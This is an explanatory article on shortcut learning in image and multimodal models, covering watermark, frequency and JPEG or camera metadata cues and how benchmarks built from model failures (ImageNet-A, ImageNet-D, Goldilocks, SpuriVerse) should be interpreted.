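The new model's overall accuracy is 4.75 points higher, although it is no better on atypical images and the gap between typical and atypical images has widened from 30 points to 35. Even if it got every atypical image wrong, it would still beat the old model. Weighting the two groups equally would cut its gain to 2.5 points, but researchers would first have to find the atypical images. If these made up 5% of each ImageNet class, they would be two or three of its 50 validation photographs.

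Li and colleagues found that many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark, but none of the validation photographs do. ResNet-50 recognises only 48% of the validation cartons. When the researchers added a similar watermark to the validation photographs, its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. For zero-shot CLIP models, the rise was 12 to 16 points, or six to eight photographs. If the validation photographs had included the watermark from the start, they would have hidden this shortcut, and ResNet-50 would have seemed good at recognising cartons.

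### Robustness tests that keep the cue

Robustness benchmarks change the images but may leave intact the cue that a model uses as a shortcut. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) worked out when a distribution shift reveals that a model relies on a shortcut. Under those conditions, accuracy on the shifted data no longer rises in step with ordinary accuracy. On most of the leading benchmarks they examined, it still did. A strong correlation between the two accuracies is therefore weak evidence that models are free of shortcuts, because the benchmark may preserve the cues those shortcuts depend on.

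A total score can also hide failures on part of a benchmark. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for groups of shifted images on which models with higher accuracy on ordinary images did worse. Some of the groups it found contained more than half of the test set. Because the search selects images that show this pattern, the pattern also needs to hold for models that weren't used in the search to count as good evidence.

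ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C seem to preserve one kind of shortcut found in ImageNet. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) looked for small sets of these patterns, about 5% of the total, that were enough for a model to recognise a class. A small ResNet recognised 66% of ordinary photographs of window screens, but 94% of versions filtered to keep only such a set.

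Models were generally more accurate on classes with these frequency shortcuts than on other classes. This held on ImageNet and on two test sets that largely preserve texture, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-Sketch the advantage disappeared, and on ImageNet-R models were less accurate on these classes than on the others. The two groups of classes may differ in other ways, and the mesh of a window screen is arguably part of the object, not a shortcut. Still, the reversal suggests that a good score on ImageNetV2 or ImageNet-C doesn't rule out reliance on such patterns.

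In many datasets used to train detectors of AI-generated images, the natural photographs and the generated images differ in JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to make files smaller. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found that detectors trained on one such dataset, GenImage, were much more likely to classify a generated image as natural after it was compressed. Compression might have destroyed the traces of generation, so the researchers also compressed natural photographs, which have no such traces. The more heavily these were compressed, the more often the detectors classified them as natural. A detector could therefore score well on a test set with the same difference in compression partly by recognising that difference.

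### What encoders know about files and cameras

General-purpose encoders also pick up such traces. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 of them for information about how an image was taken and processed, in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. They saved each ImageNet photograph with one of six JPEG settings, chosen at random, and trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from an encoder's features. The differences between the settings are hard to see, and guessing would be right 17% of the time. With features from some image-text models, the classifier's accuracy exceeded 80%. Accuracy was generally lowest for self-supervised models.

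To test whether models could identify cameras, the researchers collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with their camera records. Because a photograph's subject can reveal the camera (sports photographers use different equipment from people at parties), the researchers covered 95% of each picture and used different photographers for training and testing. With nine manufacturers to choose from, random guessing would be right 11% of the time. Every image-text model was still right more than 20% of the time, and some exceeded 30%.

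This information does no harm unless it affects what the model recognises. Ramos and colleagues tested this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, comparing two arrangements:

- **Matching:** training images of the correct class have the same JPEG setting as the test image, and all other images have a different one.
- **Clashing:** training images of the wrong classes have the same setting as the test image, and those of the correct class have a different one.

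Image-text models were often much more accurate in the matching arrangement, while the accuracy of self-supervised models changed least. But both arrangements are artificial, because they require a separate training set for every test image. When the training images had random settings, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than when all images had the same setting.

The camera test is closer to ordinary use. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Each encoder was then given one photograph and had to find its partner in a collection. One encoder was nearly perfect when the rest of the collection came from the other type of camera, but found fewer than 85% of the partners when the rest came from the same type as the given photograph. Someone searching a collection from mixed sources could easily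 run into this problem.

### Are the traces shortcuts?

A follow-up study from August 2026, *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), asked why encoders learn these traces. Its hypothesis is that certain subjects tend to go with certain cameras and file settings, so the traces help a model predict the label or caption. The study uses three measures:

- **Metadata prediction** is how accurately a linear classifier identifies the JPEG setting, camera manufacturer or other metadata from frozen features.
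- **Semantic prediction** is how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier names the object in ordinary ImageNet photographs.
- **Distraction** is how much recognition depends on the metadata. For file processing, it is the difference in accuracy between the two arrangements, |A_matching − A_clashing|. For cameras, it is the difference in the share of partners found, |R_same − R_different|.

Only distraction measures interference with recognition. It compares a very favourable arrangement with a very unfavourable one, so the loss under normal conditions should be smaller.

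Stojnić and colleagues measured the correlation between classes and JPEG settings with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1:

V = √( χ² / (n(k − 1)) ).

Here n is the number of images, k is the number of classes or of settings, whichever is smaller, and χ² measures how far the counts are from those expected if classes and settings were unrelated. V was 0.047 for standard ImageNet and 0.067 for the full collection, ImageNet-21k.

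Both values are partly noise. If classes and settings were unrelated, V would still be about 0.03 with 1,000 classes and 1.28 million images, and about 0.04 for the full collection. Correcting for this leaves roughly 0.04 and 0.05, so the correlations are real but very weak.

Models trained on the full collection had more information about metadata in their features and were more easily distracted. That fits the hypothesis, but the two collections also differ in size and number of classes. Stojnić and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the correlation themselves to isolate its effect.

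### Tying JPEG settings to classes

The experiment had four steps:

1. Combine 11 levels of JPEG quality with two levels of colour detail to get 22 settings.
2. Assign one setting at random to each ImageNet class.
3. Save each training image with its class's setting with probability p, and otherwise with a random one.
4. Train a ResNet-50 on these images, then test it on the original validation set and on a copy processed in the same way as the training images.

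Cramér's V roughly equals p here. About 45 classes share each setting, so at p = 100% a model that recognises the setting only has to choose among those classes instead of all 1,000.

As p increased, accuracy rose on the processed test set and fell on the original one. The fall was negligible for weak correlations and substantial for strong ones. A developer who tested the model only on held-out training data would have seen it improve and missed the drop in accuracy on the original photographs.

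Distraction also increased with p. The features also contained more information about resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, none of which the researchers had tied to the classes. The models seem to have learned to use fine pixel detail in general, not just JPEG traces. Two transformers gave similar results, as did a version of the experiment that tied the amount of resizing to the class.

Measurements inside the networks showed that the early layers of every ResNet-50 contained information about the JPEG setting. In the model trained on the original ImageNet, this information faded in the deeper layers, but in models trained with a strong correlation, it continued to grow. The correlation therefore seems to determine mainly whether a network discards this information.

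### Camera settings in LAION

Stojnić and colleagues then looked for correlations between topics and camera settings in the captioned images used to train image-text models. About 40 million images in Re-LAION-2B, a cleaned-up version of LAION, still have their camera records. A program sorted the captions of these images into 6,238 topics. Photographs of football, for example, tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

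They drew three subsets of 6.4 million images each and trained CLIP-style models on them from scratch.

| Subset | How they chose the images | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | evened out the topics for each combination of camera settings | 0.166 |
| Natural | random sample | 0.255 |
| Stronger | kept the 40 most common topics for each combination | 0.396 |

The models trained on the stronger subset were the most easily distracted and the worst at recognising objects. Those trained on the weaker subset were the best at recognising objects and tended to be the least distracted. Metadata prediction showed no clear pattern.

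Unlike the JPEG experiment, this one altered no pixels, and it shows the effect of weakening a natural correlation. But selecting images also changes the content of the subset. Keeping only 40 topics per combination may have made the stronger subset less varied, which alone could reduce recognition. Topics common in one subset were generally common in the others, so this is probably not the whole explanation. The increase in distraction is better evidence for the hypothesis than the loss of accuracy.

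### Two remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to augment the training images with random changes. Blurring some of them greatly reduced a ResNet-50's sensitivity to file processing but hardly affected its sensitivity to cameras. Combining blur with random colour changes and conversion to greyscale reduced both sensitivities. DINOv2's training used the same three augmentations.

The other remedy works on an encoder that has already been trained. Stojnić and colleagues add a linear layer f, which converts each feature vector x into a new one, f(x), and repeat two steps ten times:

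1. Train a classifier to identify the JPEG setting from f(x), leaving f unchanged.
2. Freeze the classifier and adjust f so that the classifier's predictions become uniform. This step also pushes apart images with the same setting and keeps f(x) close to x.

The table shows both remedies on a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet.

| | JPEG setting identified (chance: 16.7) | Manufacturer identified (chance: 11.1) | Object recognition | JPEG distraction | Resizing distraction | Camera distraction |
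|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 37.3 | 23.8 | 78.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Augmentation | 30.7 | 21.4 | 77.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Correction after training | 31.2 | 19.4 | 77.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7 | 18.9 | 76.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Using both remedies nearly eliminated JPEG distraction but reduced object recognition by 1.7 points. This loss contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that mitigation doesn't sacrifice performance. The claim fits the released encoders better, including versions of CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, where the correction left recognition unchanged or slightly improved it.

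Augmentation also raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 44.2% to 45.0% on ImageNet-C, from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R and from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. Some of this gain is probably unrelated to metadata, since training on greyscale images should help with black-and-white sketches. The correction after training is a cleaner test because it targets only JPEG settings. It improved many released encoders on these three variants, especially those most sensitive to metadata, but sometimes made less sensitive ones such as DINOv2 worse.

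Although the correction targets JPEG settings, it also reduced sensitivity to resizing and cameras. Stojnić and colleagues say this contradicts Li and colleagues' finding that suppressing one shortcut strengthens others. In Li and colleagues' work, for example, training a ResNet-50 on images with altered textures increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 40 points to 52. But both findings can be right, because JPEG, resizing and camera traces all lie in fine pixel detail, so one remedy can weaken them together, whereas a watermark and a texture are separate cues.

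### Which encoders are least affected

Self-supervised encoders such as DINO and DINOv2 are generally the least affected. In one test by Ramos and colleagues, the ten photographs most similar to a given one came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not) 70% of the time for CLIP and 54% for DINOv2, compared with about 50% by chance. The figure was 53% for a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, so training with labels doesn't always make an encoder sensitive to cameras.

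Augmentation explains part of the difference. When Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model with DINOv2's colour augmentations, file processing affected it much less. But SigLIP is less sensitive to JPEG settings than other image-text models even though it was trained without heavy augmentation. Neither study tested DINOv3 or Perception Encoder.

### How large is the effect in practice?

For models trained on ImageNet, JPEG shortcuts probably add very little to the usual scores. The natural correlation corresponds to a p of about 5%, and weak correlations caused no noticeable loss in the controlled experiment. The ordinary ResNet-50's JPEG distraction of 2.7 points comes from comparing two arrangements that would rarely occur in practice.

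It is also uncertain how much of the natural sensitivity comes from correlations. Stojnić and colleagues found that JPEG prediction fell almost to chance at p = 0, and took this as evidence that the original ImageNet contains a usable correlation. But saving the images with random settings may itself have taught the model to ignore them. They also trained a model on images generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same JPEG settings. Its features still predicted the JPEG setting of test images 30% of the time (chance is 17%) and the amount of resizing 62% of the time (chance is 33%). They suggest that the generator had reproduced traces from its own training data. Alternatively, any network that uses fine detail to recognise objects may also pick up how a file was processed.

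The effect is larger for many image-text models, as the drop from near-perfect to below 85% in the camera test shows. But that test measures how well a model finds matching photographs, and nobody, including Stojnić and colleagues, has established how much metadata contributes to these models' scores on standard benchmarks.

Users can check their own data by trying to predict an image's class from its file properties alone, such as dimensions, JPEG quality and camera model. If these predictions beat chance on the test set, a model could be using the same information. Saving all test images at the same size and JPEG quality weakens some of these cues, but traces of earlier processing and of the camera may remain. To test whether a model relies on the camera, users need photographs of every class from every type of camera.

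## Reading tests built from images that models get wrong

Ordinary test sets contain few images that expose a shortcut, so some researchers collect such images. They run one or more models on a large pool of images and keep only those the models get wrong. A low score on such a test proves that a weakness exists, but it doesn't show how often users will run into it, because the test leaves out everything the models got right.

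ImageNet-A is a severe example of this selection. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 photographs of dragonflies for it. They deleted every photograph in which either of two ResNet-50 models recognised the dragonfly in any of ten crops, or gave the correct class a confidence above 15%, which left 8,925. They then kept at most 15 photographs of each kind of mistake, which left 1,452. From these they chose 80 clear photographs by hand, about one in a thousand of those they had downloaded. Because they limited repeated mistakes, the mix of errors also differs from what a user would see.

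Comparisons between models also depend on which model was used to select the images. Suppose two models each get 500 of 10,000 images wrong, and 350 of those images are the same for both. On a test built from the first model's errors, the first model scores 0% and the second 30%. On a test built from the second model's errors, the scores are reversed, although the two models are equally accurate on the full set.

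### Selection alone can produce a low score

To build *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of 113 kinds of object with various backgrounds, textures and materials, such as a backpack in a wheat field. CLIP ViT-L/14 recognised about 94% to 96% of these pictures. The researchers then kept only the pictures that this model and three others all got wrong, and had people remove the invalid ones. A smaller CLIP model that had played no part in the selection scored 21.9% on the remaining 4,835.

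ImageNet-D contains only pictures that CLIP ViT-L/14 got wrong, so it can represent at most about one in twenty of the generated pictures. We therefore can't conclude from the 21.9% that CLIP usually fails on unusual backgrounds.

Zhang and colleagues also applied this kind of selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | Photographs that the selecting models got wrong | ImageNet-D |
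|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 11.1 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA | 79.3 | 41.4 | 49.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 65.2 | 72.0 |

They conclude that generated images are about as good as photographs for finding failures that models share. But the table also shows that selection can cut CLIP's accuracy from 68% to 11% without any new backgrounds, textures or materials. Wrong labels probably explain some of this drop, because a model that correctly identifies a mislabelled photograph is marked wrong, and the selection keeps that photograph.

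The multimodal language models LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 had an easier task. They chose between the correct class and the wrong class to which CLIP ViT-L/14 assigned the highest probability, so guessing would score 50%. LLaVA's 49.7% on ImageNet-D is therefore no better than chance and isn't comparable with CLIP's 21.9%.

### Hard for which models?

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied how the choice of selecting model affects results on language tasks. They filtered four sets of questions against each of 18 models. On one set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering against the strongest model. The ranking of the models changed with the selecting model, and scores fell the most for models built on the same base as the selecting model. Filtering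 also kept a disproportionate number of questions whose labels people disagreed about.

Images selected this way may not stay hard for long. Taori and colleagues found that among models better than ResNet-50, each additional point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. Perception Encoder now scores 89% on ImageNet-A. They also describe a language test, SWAG, on which the best model scored 59% at publication and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model reached 86%. Rapid progress on such a test may partly mean that new models don't make the same mistakes as the old model.

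### The Goldilocks Zone

In November 2026, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, automated the search for difficult images. They wanted pictures that differ visibly from the usual test photographs without changing style, as a sketch would. For image classification, the procedure is:

1. Start with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". The original photograph contributes only its class name.
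2. Have a language model, GPT-6 Luna, write ten variations. Each adds another object, changes a property of the dragonfly or changes the setting.
3. Discard captions that a second language model finds too improbable.
4. Generate one image from each remaining caption.
5. Discard images in which an object detector can't find the dragonfly.
6. Run ResNet-50 on the rest and keep the caption whose image gives it the highest loss.
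7. Return to step 2 with this caption, keeping the earlier changes, until it contains three.

One of their dragonflies ends up in front of a blurred pond, surrounded by tiny planets and perched on a teacup.

Step 3 uses perplexity. For a caption of n words (or word fragments) w₁ to wₙ,

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln p(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1}) ),

where p is the probability that the language model gives each word after reading the previous ones. Captions pass if their perplexity is below 80.

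For visual question answering, the procedure starts from a human-written caption of the image, and Gemma-4 12B replaces ResNet-50. Sivakumar and colleagues kept only questions whose answer is a physical object, so that the detector could check the answer.

They report that accuracy fell by about 45% in classification and 23% in question answering. The classification tests covered five datasets and eight models other than ResNet-50, including CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The question-answering tests covered two datasets and eight multimodal models from families such as Qwen, Gemma and InternVL.

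### Points or proportions?

The paper doesn't state whether the 45% is in percentage points or a proportion of the original accuracy, but its ImageNet results suggest points. Average accuracy across four classifiers was 77.0% after one change, 49.5% after two and 24.0% after three, so it fell by 53 points, or 69%, between the first change and the third. A second table, apparently for the same set-up, gives 74.2%, 48.5% and 31.6%, a fall of 43 points, or 57%. Both proportional falls are larger than 45%. This is only an inference, because the 45% covers all five datasets. The 23% for question answering is probably in points too, but those accuracies appear only in charts.

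It is also unclear how strongly the reported accuracies depend on selection. Step 6 keeps one caption per photograph, but the ImageNet version contains 54,008 images with one change, made from only 9,950 photographs. The accuracies may therefore cover all the images that passed the detector. In that case, the images with one change were not selected because models got them wrong, which would explain why the classifiers did about as well on them as such models usually do on ordinary photographs.

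### What else could lower the scores

Sivakumar and colleagues tested several alternative explanations.

Images generated from the unchanged captions lowered accuracy by at most 1%, and two other image generators gave similar results after three changes to the captions. Generation alone therefore can't explain the loss. But a generator may draw a dragonfly less clearly when the caption also asks for planets and a teacup, and the unchanged captions don't test for that.

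**Detector errors.** Seven people checked 699 images made without the detector and agreed with it on 521. It rejected 99 images that contained the object and passed 79 that didn't. The main text calls the detector's 84% score recall, while the supplement calls it precision. Only precision fits these counts plausibly, since a recall of 84% would mean that the detector correctly rejected just one image. About 16% of the images it passes therefore lack the object. This lowers the score of a model that would otherwise get 80% by about 13 points, much less than the full drop in accuracy. The share of images without the object could be higher among the hardest images, because ResNet-50 tends to have a high loss when the object is missing.

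**Selection against ResNet-50.** Selecting images with any of five other models, including DINOv2 and a version of CLIP, also produced large drops. The result therefore doesn't depend on ResNet-50, but each of these tests still favours images that are difficult for some model.

The perplexity filter may not remove implausible scenes, because perplexity measures whether the wording is likely, and a fluent sentence can describe an impossible scene. Changing the language model that calculates perplexity made almost no difference, but that would also happen if the filter had little effect. The instructions to GPT-6 Luna call for physically plausible changes only in the first round. In later rounds they call for a "highly distinct element" to distract from the object, and most of the loss occurs in those rounds.

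The added object may also belong to one of the dataset's classes. For all six selecting models, the chosen captions often included a hot-air balloon, and "balloon" is an ImageNet class. A classifier that outputs "balloon" is marked wrong even though the picture contains one. Adding objects also lowered accuracy more than changing the setting or the object's properties. People in the detector study could answer that both the true class and the model's predicted class were visible, but Sivakumar and colleagues don't report how often they did. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-D avoid much of this problem because people removed images that showed more than one class.

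On the classes that Goldilocks and ImageNet-D share, the models averaged 11.8% on Goldilocks images with three changes and 19.7% on ImageNet-D. Sivakumar and colleagues present the lower score as an advantage. But scores also fall when the object is missing from an image or when an image has more than one correct answer, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the test is better.

### SpuriVerse

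Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for misleading features in questions that a multimodal language model had answered incorrectly. An umbrella on a sunny day, for example, can lead a model to answer that it is raining. They found 124 such patterns in five steps:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to misleading features.
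3. Human reviewers agreed in 194 cases.
4. For each case, Stable Diffusion generated ten images with the feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer.
5. The researchers kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower when the feature was present.

The generated images make this more convincing than a plain collection of errors, but each group has only ten images. If every answer were a coin toss, about a third of the cases would still pass step 5, so some of the 124 patterns may be due to chance.

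The table shows the accuracy of seven of the 15 models they tested.

| Model | The 124 original questions | Generated images with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 47.2 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7 | 41.2 | 76.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 68.4 |
| o3 | 31.9 | 50.3 | 85.1 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 50.5 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) | 35.0 | 41.6 | 77.9 |
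| Guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original questions. GPT-4o's low score was expected, since it had already answered all of them incorrectly. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max were also used to choose the questions, in step 5. The other 12 models were not, so their scores are good evidence that the same features mislead many models. But the 124 questions are only about one in 450 of those GPT-4o answered. The true share of misleading questions may be higher, because the search missed any that GPT-4o answered correctly or whose cause it didn't recognise.

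The order of the models is unreliable. With 124 questions, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. Llama-3.2-11B tied for the highest score on the original questions in the first version of the paper, from June 2025, with 37.9%, but its score in the final version is 25.3%.

### The cost of fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on some of the patterns and tested them on the rest.

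| Fine-tuned on | Llama-3.2-11B: misleading | ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: misleading | ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 79.8 |
| Generated misleading images | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| A mixture of both | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

Training on misleading images roughly doubled accuracy on new patterns but lowered it by 14 to 17 points on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on shortcuts to answer ordinary questions. Fine-tuning may instead have taught them a new shortcut. In the training questions, the answer suggested by the most noticeable feature is always wrong, so a model could learn to avoid the obvious answer, which is usually right in ordinary questions.

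Adding a warning to the prompt took far fewer resources. When told to describe possible misleading features and then answer without relying on them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 37.9% to 51.6% accuracy on the original questions, with no loss on ordinary ones. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 16.1% to 41.9% on the original questions but fell 2 points on ordinary ones.

### Newer models

The published SpuriVerse results stop at models from early 2025, but a related test covers more recent ones. *CueClash* (2026) asks about three-dimensional relations in images where a two-dimensional cue suggests either the right or the wrong answer. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and a Gemini model were still 10 to 29 points more accurate when the cue was right. More reasoning helped. On one type of question, it reduced Opus 5.5's gap from 32 points to 10 and raised GPT-5.5's accuracy with a wrong cue from 33% to 57%.

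Tests that include both normal and misleading images are easier to interpret than collections of images that models get wrong, because they show how much the misleading cue lowers accuracy. *MVI-Bench* (2025) pairs normal images with misleading ones, though very few of its cases involve spurious correlations.

### Combining the scores with average accuracy

Users need to know q, the share of misleading cases in their own data, to combine the two kinds of score. Overall accuracy is then a weighted average of the two, as with typical and atypical images in the previous section.

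If a change to a model gains G points on misleading cases and loses L points on ordinary ones, it improves overall accuracy only when q, the share of misleading cases, is greater than L / (L + G). This threshold is 14.0 / (14.0 + 43.2), or about 24%, for the Qwen model fine-tuned on misleading images, and 30% for Llama. Training on the mixture lowers the thresholds to 19% and 23%. All four are far above the one in 450 questions that Yang and colleagues found, so fine-tuning of this kind would reduce accuracy for most users. It could still be worthwhile if errors on misleading cases did much more harm than others.

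Users can estimate q by checking a random sample of their own images. If none of 300 contains the misleading pattern, they can be about 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than 1% of their images. The sample must be random, because a collection of reported errors would have the same bias as the benchmarks.

A user choosing between two models should first compare their average accuracy on the user's own images. A test built from failures can then show which mistakes to expect. It can also help separate two otherwise equal models if neither they nor any closely related model was used to select the images.
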